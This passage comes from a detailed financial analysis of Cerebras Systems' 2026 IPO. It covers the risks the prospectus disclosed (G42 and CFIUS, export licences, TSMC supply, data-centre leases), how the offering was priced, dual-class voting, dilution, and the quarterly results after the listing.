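| Foreign-investment review | CFIUS still considering a request to withdraw the notice | No pending review | The companies withdrew the notice, and G42's share purchase lapsed |
| Few customers | Depends on "one customer, G42" | Depends on "a limited number", including OpenAI, G42, MBZUAI and AWS | More names, but still very few large buyers |
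| Export licences | One licence, for the CS-2 | Licences for the CS-2, CS-3 and future CS-4 | Wider permission, with strict conditions |
| Conflict in the Gulf | "Heightened attention" to US relations with the region | War may endanger "local infrastructure and operations" | A war in the region |
| Wafer supply | "No formalized long-term supply or allocation commitments" from TSMC | The same words | Cerebras needs far more wafers, by fixed dates |
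| Data-centre leases | May be left with leases it "cannot terminate or recoup" | The same warning, plus several pages on landlords, fees and power | Lease costs rose almost sixfold in 2025, and a $2.2 billion lease followed |
| Cost of the cloud business | Must lease data centres and keep enough machines | Must also make "significant capital expenditures" | Cerebras now pays for the machines it rents out |
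| Competitors | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Alphabet, among others | Adds Amazon, Oracle and CoreWeave | Some competitors are also customers |

### What is left of the G42 review

The biggest change is that Cerebras no longer had an open CFIUS case to report in the final prospectus. It mentioned government approval of investments only in general terms, such as in a warning that new trade restrictions could make that approval harder to get. That warning was already in the 2024 version.

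G42 never bought the shares that CFIUS had reviewed, so its stake is much smaller than the roughly 15% it would otherwise have had. It bought about 1.4 million shares in 2021 and about 3.6 million more later by exercising warrants. If it had sold none of them, it owned about 5 million shares after the IPO, or 2.3% of the company.

G42's share of the votes was even smaller. All the shares that existed at the end of 2025, including any G42 had kept from 2021, became Class B shares at the IPO, with 20 votes each. G42's newer shares are almost certainly Class N shares, which have no votes, because Cerebras issued about that many Class N shares in early 2026. On these assumptions, G42 had less than 1% of the votes.

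Neither company has published any conditions attached to the clearance. Any conditions on the purchase would no longer apply. CFIUS could have asked for other promises, such as ones about access to chip designs, and its confidentiality rules would keep them secret. But Cerebras would have had to warn investors about any promise that seriously restricted its business, and it mentioned none among its risks.

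### How export licences work

CFIUS reviews who invests in American companies, while the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what those companies sell abroad. Whether a seller needs a BIS licence depends on the product, the destination and the buyer.

In October 2023, BIS extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to a group of countries that includes the UAE. The rule covers some of the components in Cerebras's machines. It also covers buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by ordering through a subsidiary in Dubai.

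BIS can refuse an application or take a long time to decide. If it grants a licence, it can limit the quantity or the duration and impose conditions on both seller and buyer. It can also revoke the licence, and Cerebras warned that this could happen after the company had built the machines.

In 2024 Cerebras had one export licence for the UAE, which let it send CS-2 machines to G42. The licence was of little use because Cerebras had already stopped selling the CS-2 in favour of the CS-3. This did no harm at the time, since G42's machines were staying in the United States and didn't need a licence.

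Outside analysts disagreed about how much the export rules mattered. Constellation Research thought they "loom large" for a company with nearly all its revenue tied to a customer in the UAE. The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* presumed that Cerebras's machines would face no export controls because the UAE is an American ally. The licence requirement was in fact almost a year old, but this was a fair guess about the rules' effect, since Cerebras wrote in the S-1 that they had not yet hurt its business in the UAE.

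By May 2026 Cerebras had licences to export the CS-2, the CS-3 and the future CS-4 to G42 and MBZUAI in the UAE. The licences require Cerebras and its customers to take "rigorous" security measures to stop anyone from diverting or misusing the machines. If Cerebras or a customer breaks the conditions, Cerebras could lose a licence and face fines or criminal penalties.

Cerebras also dropped its 2024 assurances that all of G42's machines were staying in the United States and that export rules had not hurt its business in the UAE. It did not report any harm from the rules. But a company usually seeks licences for its current and next products only if it expects to ship them, so Cerebras probably depends more on its licences than it did in 2024, even though they now cover much more.

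### A friendlier policy without a settled rule

US policy towards the UAE first tightened and then loosened. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, BIS published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have sorted countries into three tiers and limited how much AI computing power those in the middle tier, including the UAE, could import. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. The same month, Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments presented plans for a very large AI campus that G42 would build. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s.

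Cerebras's wider licences fit this change of direction. However, BIS had promised new rules to replace the framework, and when Cerebras went public in May 2026 it still could not tell investors what those rules would contain. Its licences covered particular products and customers, and the government can withdraw such licences more easily than it can change a general rule.

The risk from remote use is also uncertain. The Next Platform pointed out in 2024 that much would depend on who rented computing time on the machines and what they did with it. A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers was still pending in 2026. By then Cerebras was also watching the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend export controls to the use of American chips over the internet. Both measures would affect Cerebras more than in 2024 because it now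 sells much more of its computing power through the cloud.

The war in the Middle East was a new risk, and a licence does not reduce it. Cerebras warned that the war could endanger infrastructure in the region where G42 and MBZUAI are based. It also has some employees in the UAE, and its customers there supplied 86% of its revenue in 2025.

### One factory owner in Taiwan

TSMC makes every Cerebras wafer, and the two companies developed the manufacturing process together. In both prospectuses, Cerebras warned in almost the same words that TSMC had made no long-term promise to supply it. TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice or raise its prices. It also makes chips for Cerebras's competitors, some of which buy far more wafers.

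Cerebras orders from TSMC and most other suppliers one purchase at a time, so it is not committed to buying wafers it may not need. At the end of 2025, its non-cancellable purchase commitments under contracts with more than a year to run came to only $7.1 million. But committing to so little also gives Cerebras little claim on a factory's capacity when other customers want it too.

Changing manufacturers would take Cerebras too long to be a realistic answer to a sudden shortage. Like any chip designer leaving TSMC, it would have to adapt its design, but it would also need a new process for making a working chip out of a whole wafer. Building a large stockpile would not be easy either, because wafers have long lead times and Cerebras has to order them before it knows how many it will need.

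The warning hardly changed, but the consequences of a shortage could now be more serious. In 2024 Cerebras gave the example of a supplier that had shipped parts late at the end of 2023, which delayed a delivery, though Cerebras still met its obligations to the customer. Since then it has promised OpenAI 750 megawatts of capacity, which would take between 17,000 and 30,000 wafers, depending on the generation of machine. If Cerebras misses the dates, OpenAI could be allowed to cancel.

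SemiAnalysis estimates that a bare wafer costs about $20,000, so even 30,000 wafers would bring TSMC $600 million over three years. That is a small order for TSMC, and Cerebras can't count on priority over Nvidia.

An earthquake or a conflict with China could also stop production in Taiwan. Nvidia and many other chip companies face the same risk, so it does not put Cerebras at much of a disadvantage. But in both versions Cerebras warned that a disaster may excuse its suppliers from delivering without excusing Cerebras from its own commitments to customers.

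### Long leases and short customer contracts

Customers who buy machines from Cerebras house them, but when Cerebras rents out computing time, it has to lease the data centre itself and find customers for as long as the lease lasts. This business was a month old when Cerebras filed to go public in 2024, and the company devoted only part of one sentence in the filing to the risk of being left with leases it didn't need.

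In the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras described a mismatch between its costs and its income. Its data-centre leases are long and hard to end early, while most of its cloud customers either pay for what they use or reserve capacity for a shorter time. Developers who pay as they go have made no commitment, and Cerebras noted that many of its cloud customers are start-ups that may not survive.

Cerebras's ten-year Canadian lease costs roughly $220 million a year. If one customer took all the space for four years and then left, Cerebras would still owe about $1.3 billion for the remaining six. It could look for a new customer, probably at a lower price if it was in a hurry, or keep paying rent while the machines sat idle.

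Cerebras can also try to pay to leave its leases early. Many of them contain "liquidated damages" clauses, which set in advance what a tenant owes for breaking the contract. Cerebras describes these sums as substantial but did not publish them, so investors can't work out whether leaving would be much cheaper than staying. Cerebras would also lose money on any machines it could not use elsewhere.

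Cerebras is most likely to want to leave its data-centre leases when demand for AI computing has fallen and other companies are also trying to get rid of space. Landlords would probably be less willing to let it go then than in 2026, when space was scarce and they might have found another tenant quickly.

The mismatch was still fairly small in 2025. Lease costs rose from $18.9 million to $109.4 million that year, but $75.3 million of this was for leases of less than a year. At the end of December, Cerebras still owed $318.9 million in fixed payments on its longer leases, including those for offices. The Canadian lease alone is about seven times that amount. Cerebras was replacing short leases with long ones, which gives it more certainty about space and price but makes forecasting mistakes much more expensive.

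Cerebras could also lease too little data-centre space and fail to deliver what it had sold. Its machines need liquid cooling and a lot of power, so many buildings require extensive work before it can use them. The company also warned that governments had imposed moratoria on new data centres and that energy prices were rising, partly because of the war in the Middle East. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for electricity, but other cloud customers may not.

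Several of these problems had already happened. Cerebras had had outages, sometimes because too many people were using its service at once, and had given customers credits or refunds. Its disputes with data-centre providers were still costing it money when it went public.

### Paying for the machines

Landlords want security from a young company that has usually lost money. Cerebras said it had needed large upfront payments or financial guarantees to get data-centre space. According to the final prospectus, it had a credit line of up to $250 million from Morgan Stanley. At first, Cerebras could use it only for letters of credit to landlords and developers, which are a bank's promises to pay if the tenant doesn't. Cerebras initially had to back these promises with its own cash, so the credit line reassured landlords without giving the company more money to spend. After the IPO, Cerebras could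 use a larger credit line for other purposes too, if it met certain financial tests.

The machines cost much more than the guarantees. SemiAnalysis estimates that the parts cost $450,000 per wafer, so the 17,000 to 30,000 wafers for OpenAI would cost between $7.7 billion and $13.5 billion. Cerebras received $5.42 billion from the IPO. OpenAI's payments will cover part of the difference as each batch of machines starts working, but Cerebras has to build the machines first.

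Cerebras told investors that it had enough money for at least the next 12 months but expected to need "significant additional capital" later. Selling more shares would leave existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company, and borrowing would add fixed payments on top of its rent.

### Did Cerebras "de-risk" itself?

Sacra came closest to claiming that Cerebras had "de-risked" itself, arguing that new contracts had offset the company's dependence on G42. TechInsights thought Cerebras had not dealt with either customer concentration or geopolitics.

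TechInsights overstated the geopolitical risk. The review that had stopped the first IPO was over, G42 had a small stake with few votes, and Cerebras had licences for the products it was selling. The remaining risks were serious, but most were not specific to Cerebras, since Nvidia also depends on Taiwan and needs licences to sell to the UAE.

Sacra's case is weaker on the risks that replaced Cerebras's dependence on Abu Dhabi. The OpenAI contract reduced that dependence by committing Cerebras to build on a scale it had never attempted. The new risks are also connected. In 2024, late wafers from TSMC would mostly have delayed sales. Now they may cause Cerebras to miss its deadlines with OpenAI, which could then cancel the contract and demand its $1 billion loan back, while Cerebras would still owe rent on the data centres.

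The claim is therefore true of Cerebras as a candidate for an IPO, but not as a business. In 2024 investors could not know how CFIUS would decide, and Cerebras could do little except wait. In 2026 investors could read about the leases, suppliers and delivery dates, and pay less for the shares if these worried them. Cerebras also had more control over these problems and, after the IPO, far more cash to deal with them. But the sums at stake had grown from a $335 million share purchase and $1.43 billion of hardware orders to a contract worth more than $20 billion. Delivering on time also soon proved difficult. Within a month of listing, Cerebras was renting machines back from a customer.

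## How the offering was priced and how the shares first traded

Demand was strong despite these risks. Cerebras began its road show on 4 May, and by 13 May it had raised its price range and set a final price well above the new range. It still had orders for far more shares than it was selling.

### From $2 billion to $5.55 billion

| Date in 2026 | Shares | Price per share | Total | Who gave the figures |
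|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | – | – | About $2 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 1 May | – | – | Up to $4 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 4 May | 28 million | $115–125 | $3.2–3.5 billion | Cerebras |
| 8 May | 28 million | $125–135 | $3.5–3.8 billion | Unnamed sources |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150–160 | $4.5–4.8 billion | Cerebras |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion | Cerebras |
| 15 May | 34.5 million | $185 | $6.38 billion | Cerebras |

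On Friday 8 May, people familiar with the sale expected Cerebras to raise the top of its price range by $10, to $135, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range* (2026). But on Sunday, Reuters reported a range of $150 to $160, as cited in Bloomberg's *Cerebras to Boost Price of IPO to as High as $160* (2026), and Cerebras filed that range the next morning. By Tuesday, the company was telling investors to expect a price above even that range, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Guide IPO Pricing Above Range* (2026).

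The offering raised $5.55 billion, $2.05 billion more than it would have at the top of the first price range. About $1.68 billion of the increase came from the higher price and $370 million from the two million extra shares.

The usual figure of $5.55 billion for the offering leaves out the over-allotment shares. Banks normally sell these to clients along with the rest, so they initially owe more shares than the company has issued. They buy the missing shares on the market if the price falls below the offer price, or use their option to buy them from the company if it rises. Cerebras's shares rose, so the banks bought all 4.5 million over-allotment shares from the company. Cerebras (2026) announced the final total of $6.38 billion when the sale closed on 15 May. The company kept about $6.22 billion after fees and expenses.

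### How orders move a price

Some funds set a maximum price on their orders, while others will pay whatever price the company chooses. If the banks had 28 million shares to sell and orders for 200 million at $120, 120 million at $140 and 35 million at $190, they could sell every share at any of these prices. But at $190 they would have to fill most orders almost completely, including those from funds that had asked for more than they wanted or planned to sell the next morning. Banks therefore usually recommend a price low enough that they can still turn many buyers away.

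A fund has little reason to offer $180 when the company is asking for $125, so the banks learn little from the orders about demand above the top of the price range. If most funds accept the top price, the company can file a higher range, and funds that keep their orders show they will pay more. Cerebras tested demand this way when it raised its range and again, less formally, when it told investors to expect a price above the new range.

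By 8 May, Cerebras had orders for more than 20 times the shares on offer. Those orders came to at least 560 million shares, or $70 billion at $125 each. The whole company would have only about 213 million shares after the sale, worth less than $27 billion at that price. Funds exaggerate their orders in a popular offering because they expect to receive only a fraction of what they request, so a fund that wants 100,000 shares may ask for a million. The multiple shows that investors were competing for shares, but it doesn't measure how much they would have spent.

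The multiple also dates from before Cerebras raised the price range. News reports repeated it after the company set the price at $185, but nobody published the number of orders at that price. Some funds may have reduced or withdrawn their orders by then.

### Why the company had several values at one price

Cerebras had 215,110,345 shares after selling the first 30 million. At $185 each, they were worth $39.8 billion, or 78 times the company's 2025 revenue. Quartz (2026) instead gave CNBC's figure of $56.4 billion, a "fully diluted" value that, like the $23 billion from the Series H round, also counts options and warrants. The final prospectus lists these separately:

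| | Millions of shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the basic count | 215.1 | $39.8 billion |
| Employees' stock options | 28.4 | $5.2 billion |
| Stock awards to employees and founders | 24.7 | $4.6 billion |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 | $6.2 billion |
| Amazon's warrant | 2.7 | $0.5 billion |
| Non-voting shares issued in early 2026 | 3.7 | $0.7 billion |
| **Total** | **308.0** | **$57.0 billion** |

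This total is within about 1% of CNBC's. The basic count is too low for judging what buyers paid for the business, because employees can exercise their options for an average of only $4.97 a share. The full count is too high because nine million of the awards depend on the stock meeting market targets, and roughly 14.6 million of OpenAI's shares depend on capacity it has not committed to buy. Without those two groups, the value at the offer price was about $52.6 billion.

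Comparing a basic valuation with one that includes options and warrants can hide a large change in the share price. On 2 May, The Next Web reported a planned valuation of roughly $40 billion. That figure must have included options and warrants, because the basic value at the top of the first price range was less than $27 billion. The final price was 48% above the top of that range, but it gave a basic value of $39.8 billion, almost the same as the earlier figure.

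These valuations depended on rapid growth. *Cerebras soars almost 70% by market close in a true blockbuster IPO* (Garfinkle, 2026) reported Feldman's rough calculation of the possible market, in which the world's 47 million software engineers would spend nearly $5 trillion a year if each used $100,000 of tokens. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed $100,000, and most of the spending could go to Cerebras's competitors. Feldman also said nobody knows how big the market is.

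### The first day of trading

On 14 May the shares opened at $350, 89% above the offer price, and rose as high as $385, according to Axios' *Cerebras success could lead to IPO wave* (2026). Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) reported that the exchange halted trading at one point because the price was moving so fast. The shares closed at $311.07, up 68% from the offer price but down 11% from the opening price.

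The reported market values made the fall during the day look much larger than it was because they used different share counts. SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras stock jumps 68% from initial offering price* (2026) put the company's value at more than $100 billion early in the day and $67 billion at the close. The first figure includes options and warrants, since the basic count gives only $83 billion even at $385 a share. The second uses the basic count, on which the value fell from $75 billion at the opening price to $67 billion. GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* gave a closing value that fits the count with options and warrants.

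Early investors had large gains on paper. Axios valued Benchmark's stake at $5.5 billion, about 20 times the $268 million it had invested. Benchmark and another early investor, Fabrica Ventures, told Morningstar's *Cerebras sees blockbuster demand, setting stage for US AI IPO frenzy* that they had not sold in the IPO. This is weak evidence of their confidence, because all the shares in the offering were new ones issued by Cerebras, and no existing investor sold any. Their stated plans to keep their shares after the lock-up are stronger evidence.

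### Did Cerebras sell too cheaply?

At the first day's closing price, 30 million shares would have raised $9.33 billion, $3.78 billion more than Cerebras got for them. Including the over-allotment shares, the difference was $4.35 billion, more than eight times the company's 2025 revenue. Cerebras raised $6.38 billion by selling 34.5 million shares. At the closing price, it could have raised that amount by selling about 20.5 million, which would have left its existing owners with a larger part of the company.

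On this view, Cerebras gave billions of dollars to the banks' clients. The banks had known about the heavy demand for days and could have tested a higher price. But raising the price by a dollar would have earned the banks only about 2.35 cents a share and cost their clients a dollar a share in profit.

At Cerebras's request, the banks reserved up to 1.5 million shares for long-serving employees and people picked by management, possibly including business partners, friends and family. If they bought all 1.5 million, their shares had gained $189 million by the close of the first day. Buyers not bound by another lock-up agreement could sell immediately.

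The closing price of $311.07 came from the day's last trades, in a market with few shares available. Nobody had offered to buy all 34.5 million shares at that price. A fund that wanted a million shares and received 50,000 might have paid far more per share for the rest than it would have paid for the full million in the offering. To sell everything at $311, Cerebras would have needed many more buyers willing to pay that price after the keenest had bought all they wanted.

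The lock-up made this shortage worse. On the first day, only about 17% of the company's shares were free to trade, including those that employees could sell. Axios wrote that around 30 million more became available on 15 May, but up to 27.7 million of these stayed locked up until after the first-quarter results.

Cerebras also had good reason to accept a price it was sure to get, because it had already failed to go public once and needed money to build machines for OpenAI. Nick Smith, an analyst at Renaissance Capital, told Morningstar that the AI business "can turn on a dime" and that Cerebras was wise to list before bigger companies overshadowed it.

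Cerebras could probably have charged somewhat more than $185 a share, but not $311. Selling more shares at $185 might have been even better, because it would have raised more money and eased the shortage of shares. Existing owners who expected the price to rise would have resisted, because each new share would have reduced their percentage of the company.

The later share price also weakens the claim that Cerebras sold its shares too cheaply. On 11 November, EconoTimes put the stock about 45% below the $185 offer price, so investors who had bought in the offering and still held their shares had lost money. A higher offer price would have raised more cash for Cerebras, but it would also have increased the losses of investors it may later ask for more money.

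### One vote against twenty

Investors in the offering bought Class A shares, which had one vote each, while the Class B shares held by earlier owners had 20. The new investors bought 13.9% of the company but got 0.8% of the votes, and Class B holders kept the other 99.2%. Cerebras's executives, directors and largest shareholders together had 50.8% of the votes, enough to choose the board if they agreed.

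Class B holders can exchange their shares for Class A shares at any time. Employees were due to exchange about 10.8 million around the time of the IPO, which would give the remaining Class B holders a larger share of the vote. Class B shares carry 20 votes each, so they have a majority of the votes as long as they make up more than one in 21 of the voting shares. Early investors could therefore sell most of their stock without the public gaining control.

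The usual argument for such a structure is that it lets managers pursue long projects without worrying about a hostile takeover or an impatient fund. That argument fits Cerebras better than most companies, since its chip took years to develop. The drawback is that public shareholders can't force a change if managers miss their deadlines or leave the accounting weaknesses unfixed. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, and shareholders can remove them early only for misconduct or another serious cause.

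Buyers in 2026 got almost no power to act on concerns about Cerebras's chief executive, Feldman, and this matters more because of his history. Garfinkle recalled that in 2024 some prospective investors had worried about Feldman's guilty plea in the 2000s in an accounting fraud case at a previous company. The 2026 buyers evidently accepted that risk.

### $29.51 of assets for $185

A prospectus must compare the price of a new share with the company's net tangible assets per share, meaning its physical and financial assets minus its debts, divided by the number of shares. Cerebras estimated this figure at $29.51 after the sale of the first 30 million shares, which was $155.49 less than the offering price. Companies call this difference *dilution*.

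Most of the $29.51 came from the new investors, since the offering's net proceeds were about $25 for each share in the company. Cerebras had net assets of $5.07 a share before the sale, so the older owners' shares each gained $24.44 in assets when the offering closed.

The figure of $29.51 a share seems a little too low. It counts the 11.4 million Series H shares that Cerebras sold in early 2026, but uses the company's assets at 31 December 2025, before it received $1 billion for those shares. Adding that money gives about $34 a share, not counting any losses in early 2026.

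Another comparison in the same part of the prospectus is more misleading. According to Cerebras, existing shareholders had paid a total of $938.6 million, or $5.07 a share. But investors in the Series G round alone had paid $1.1 billion. The $938.6 million matches the company's net assets before the offering, so Cerebras appears to have used that figure instead of what shareholders had paid. New investors did pay much more per share than earlier ones had on average, but less than the 36 times as much calculated from the $5.07 figure.

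Net assets are a poor measure of a fast-growing company's worth, because buyers are paying mainly for future profits, but they help show how much shareholders might recover if those profits never come. On Cerebras's own figures, net assets per share were only 16% of the offer price, and the company planned to spend much of the cash included in those assets.

New investors' stake will also shrink as existing options, awards and warrants turn into shares. Cerebras calculated that it would fall from 13.9% to 9.9% if all of them did. Shares issued under future employee pay plans would reduce it further.

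### What the money was for

Cerebras gave only one specific use for the proceeds, a $416.1 million tax bill. The IPO met the remaining conditions for employees to receive about 4.8 million shares, which count as taxable pay. Cerebras withheld about 2.2 million of these shares and used cash from the offering to pay the employees' tax. The payment used almost 8% of the net proceeds from the first 30 million shares. A higher offer price would have increased the tax bill.

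The rest was for running the company and buying equipment. Cerebras said it might also buy other businesses or technology but had no commitments to do so. Managers therefore had wide freedom in how to spend more than $5 billion. The most likely large expense was machines for OpenAI.

### Among the listings of 2026

When Cerebras raised its range on 11 May, the planned offering was the world's largest IPO of the year so far, according to Dealogic data reported by Quartz (2026). Bloomberg also ranked it first, excluding offerings that included private placements. The final $6.38 billion was almost two-thirds of the total raised by all 34 US IPOs in the first quarter. Another AI-related listing that week, by the property company Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust, raised $1.75 billion.

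It was also the largest US listing by a chip company, ahead of the $5.23 billion that the chip designer Arm raised in 2023, according to Capital Brief's *Cerebras nearly doubles in Nasdaq debut, capping largest US semiconductor listing*. Several outlets called it the biggest US technology IPO since Uber raised roughly $8 billion in 2019, which is true only if one excludes the electric-vehicle maker Rivian, which raised $12 billion in 2021. Fortune (2026) included Rivian in its comparison.

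Cerebras listed ahead of much larger companies. SpaceX was due to follow in June, and Anthropic and OpenAI were considering offerings later in the year. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in its November offering, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was almost 15 times the $5.55 billion from Cerebras's first 30 million shares.

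## What the results since the listing show

Cerebras published its first results as a listed company on 23 June 2026, six weeks after its IPO at $185 a share. It had published two more quarterly reports by mid-November. Sales grew strongly in all three quarters, and Cerebras raised its full-year forecast twice. The shares fell after the June and August reports. By the November report they were almost half below the IPO price, but they rose after it.

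| Millions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 23 June | 12 August | 12 November |
| Revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Growth in revenue over a year | 94% | 74% | 55% |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Hardware revenue | 110.6 | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| Cloud and other services | 82.8 | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
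| Core gross margin | 47% | 41% | 36–40% (estimate) |
| Net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | about 162 (estimate) |
| Forecast of 2026 core revenue | 855–865 | 880–890 | 940–960 |
| Share price after the report | Down about 10% | Down almost 20% | Up about 17% |

The figures for the first two quarters come from Cerebras's announcements in June (Cerebras, 2026) and August. Most of the third-quarter figures come from 24/7 Wall St., which took them from the company's SEC filing. The 20% gross margin comes from Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026).

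### Why core revenue differs from reported revenue

Between the first and second quarters, reported revenue fell by 7% while core revenue rose by 10%. Core revenue, Cerebras's own measure, adds back the value of customers' warrants, which accounting rules deduct from revenue as a discount. It also leaves out "pass-through" revenue, the money customers pay to reimburse data-centre costs.

| Millions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
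|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Plus deduction for warrants | 2.1 | 44.3 | 36.4 |
| Minus pass-through revenue | 4.1 | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| **Core revenue** | **191.3** | **209.9** | **230.9** |

The third-quarter pass-through figure is the amount needed to make the other three agree.

Leaving out pass-through revenue makes the business easier to judge, because that revenue earns almost nothing. In the second quarter, Cerebras collected $14.5 million of it and spent $14.1 million of that. Adding back the warrants is more generous to the company, because the shares are part of what it gives up to win a sale. In the third quarter, they were worth 15% of revenue before they were deducted. Core revenue is a fair guide to how much customers are buying, but it overstates what shareholders get from those sales.

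The warrants distorted hardware revenue most. Reuters' *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026) reported that hardware sales had fallen from $70.3 million to $54.1 million in a year. Feldman attributed the decline to the normal ups and downs of hardware sales, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. But the decline that worried investors came entirely from a $28.0 million deduction for warrants. Before the deduction, hardware revenue was $82.1 million, 17% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, hardware revenue fell both with and without the deduction, with the core figure down 11% to $86 million.

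These hardware deductions probably come from G42's warrants, since OpenAI rents its capacity rather than buying hardware. Only about $19 million of the $36.4 million third-quarter deduction came out of cloud revenue. OpenAI's share of revenue before the deduction was therefore at most about 37%, compared with 44% if the whole deduction had been OpenAI's.

### Employee shares and a profit from interest

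Most of the $450.5 million loss in the second quarter came from the IPO. Cerebras recorded $377 million of share-based pay, mainly for shares that employees could receive only once the company was public. Without share-based pay, the payroll tax on it and the deduction for warrants, the loss would have been about $7 million.

Share-based pay was still $155.1 million in the third quarter, almost three-quarters of reported revenue, compared with $9.6 million in the first.

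News outlets disagreed about whether the third quarter was profitable. Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) reported an adjusted profit of $29.8 million, when analysts had expected an adjusted loss of $38.4 million. 24/7 Wall St. reported a loss of 67 cents a share, against an expected loss of 14 cents, and called it a big miss. Subtracting share-based pay and the warrants from the adjusted profit gives a net loss of about $162 million, which fits the 67 cents. The analysts' 14 cents must have left out share-based pay, which alone cost more than 60 cents a share, so Cerebras did better than they expected on a like-for-like basis.

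Cerebras's business of selling machines and computing time lost money even on an adjusted basis. Wheatley gives an adjusted operating margin of –14%, a loss of about $32 million on core revenue of $230.9 million. To report an adjusted profit, Cerebras must therefore have earned about $62 million from other sources, mostly interest on the cash it had raised. That income will shrink as the company spends the cash on machines.

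The operating margin was still better than the –25% to –23% Cerebras had forecast in August. In dollars, the loss was about the same as in the second quarter, although core revenue had grown by $21 million.

### A shortage of finished buildings

Cerebras had contracts for far more computing capacity than it could switch on. In June, Feldman said that "buildings are the limiting factor" (Dina, 2026, *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites*). In November, he confirmed that deliveries to OpenAI were late and blamed industry-wide shortages of land and power. He said chip manufacturing was not the cause.

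Cerebras's behaviour supports this explanation, though a chief executive has reason to prefer it to weak demand or manufacturing problems. Since June the company has been renting back machines it had sold to an existing customer, which it would not do if it were short of orders.

Cerebras said in August that it had added production lines at three contract manufacturers and that its manufacturing capacity would grow more than tenfold in 2026. It had also secured the wafers it needed from TSMC for "continued growth", though it didn't say for how long or on what terms. Advanced packaging, which many GPUs need, was scarce, but Cerebras's chip doesn't use it.

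The evidence of strong demand is weaker for customers other than OpenAI, whose contract still makes up most of the backlog. Cerebras clearly had enough orders to fill the buildings it could open in 2026, but it is less clear whether it has enough other customers to fill the buildings planned for later.

Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of capacity in August, counting both running sites and those under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. By November it had 700 megawatts. OpenAI's payments indicate that most of this was not yet running. If OpenAI pays $20 billion for 750 megawatts over three or four years, each megawatt earns Cerebras roughly $7 million to $9 million a year. OpenAI's $72 million in the third quarter would then correspond to an average of 30 to 45 megawatts in service, compared with the reported delivery pace of 250 megawatts a year. The estimate is rough, since prices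 may differ between generations of machine and a site that opened in September adds little to a quarterly average.

Feldman expects to triple revenue in 2027, to about $2.85 billion if 2026 ends in the middle of the forecast range. To reach that, Cerebras would need to run an average of about 280 to 380 megawatts over the year, if hardware sales stay at their third-quarter level and other cloud customers pay what OpenAI pays. Opening 700 megawatts by December 2027 would not be enough if most of the sites opened in the autumn.

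### How a late site affects the accounts

OpenAI pays for capacity only after Cerebras delivers it, so an unfinished building delays all the revenue from the machines meant for it. At the prices above, a 50-megawatt site that opens three months late moves $80 million to $110 million of revenue into a later period, more than a third of Cerebras's core revenue in the third quarter. Unless the delay is long enough to let OpenAI cancel, Cerebras should still collect the money eventually, because OpenAI's commitment runs for years.

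Cerebras has to hire staff, order parts and often start paying for a site before it can bill customers. In June the company told analysts that its cloud margin would fall temporarily while it rented capacity and built its own sites, according to MarketBeat (2026).

As a stopgap, Cerebras is renting back machines whose sale it has already recorded. According to Webull's transcript of the August call, renting them back lowered gross margin by about five percentage points, or roughly $10 million on the second quarter's core revenue. This accounts for most of the fall in core gross margin, from 46.5% in the first quarter to 40.6% in the second. The core margin on cloud services fell further, from 53% to 42%.

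The building shortage explains much less of the fall in reported gross margin, which was 14% in the second quarter and 20% in the third. Warrants reduce revenue without reducing costs, and some share-based pay counts as a cost of production. The warrants and share-based pay together account for most of the 26-point gap between the reported and core margins in the second quarter.

Yicai compared the 20% margin with the 35.7% that analysts had expected, but the analysts were probably forecasting the core margin, in which case the two figures aren't comparable. Adding back the warrants and a plausible amount of share-based pay gives a core margin of 36% to 40%, close to the 38% to 40% Cerebras had forecast. The company expected an improvement in the fourth quarter, when more of its own sites were due to open.

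Late delivery can also cost Cerebras money through service credits, which reduce a customer's bill. Cerebras had already given such credits after outages. It mentioned none for OpenAI in its June and August announcements, but companies normally subtract credits from revenue, so small ones would not be noticeable in the totals.

Selling machines outright avoids the shortage of space because the buyer provides the building. Hardware sales may have kept third-quarter revenue from missing forecasts. Analysts had expected core revenue of $214.7 million, including $64.6 million from hardware, which leaves about $150 million for cloud services. Hardware revenue was $21 million higher than expected, and cloud revenue was about $5 million lower. The two forecasts may come from slightly different groups of analysts, but the pattern is what one would expect if Cerebras had plenty of machines and too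 little space to install them. Feldman told analysts in November that long waits for GPUs were creating an opportunity to sell hardware.

### Paying for the capacity

Cerebras spent $417 million on property and equipment in the second quarter, three times as much as in the first. It could easily afford this, as it still had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, including $685 million that was restricted.

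Machines for the 700 megawatts will cost far more, probably $7 billion to $13 billion for parts alone. Customer payments should cover some of that, but they will arrive later if the buildings are finished late.

Before the IPO, Cerebras arranged a five-year credit line of up to $850 million with a group of banks. At the end of June, the only loan on its balance sheet was still the one from OpenAI.

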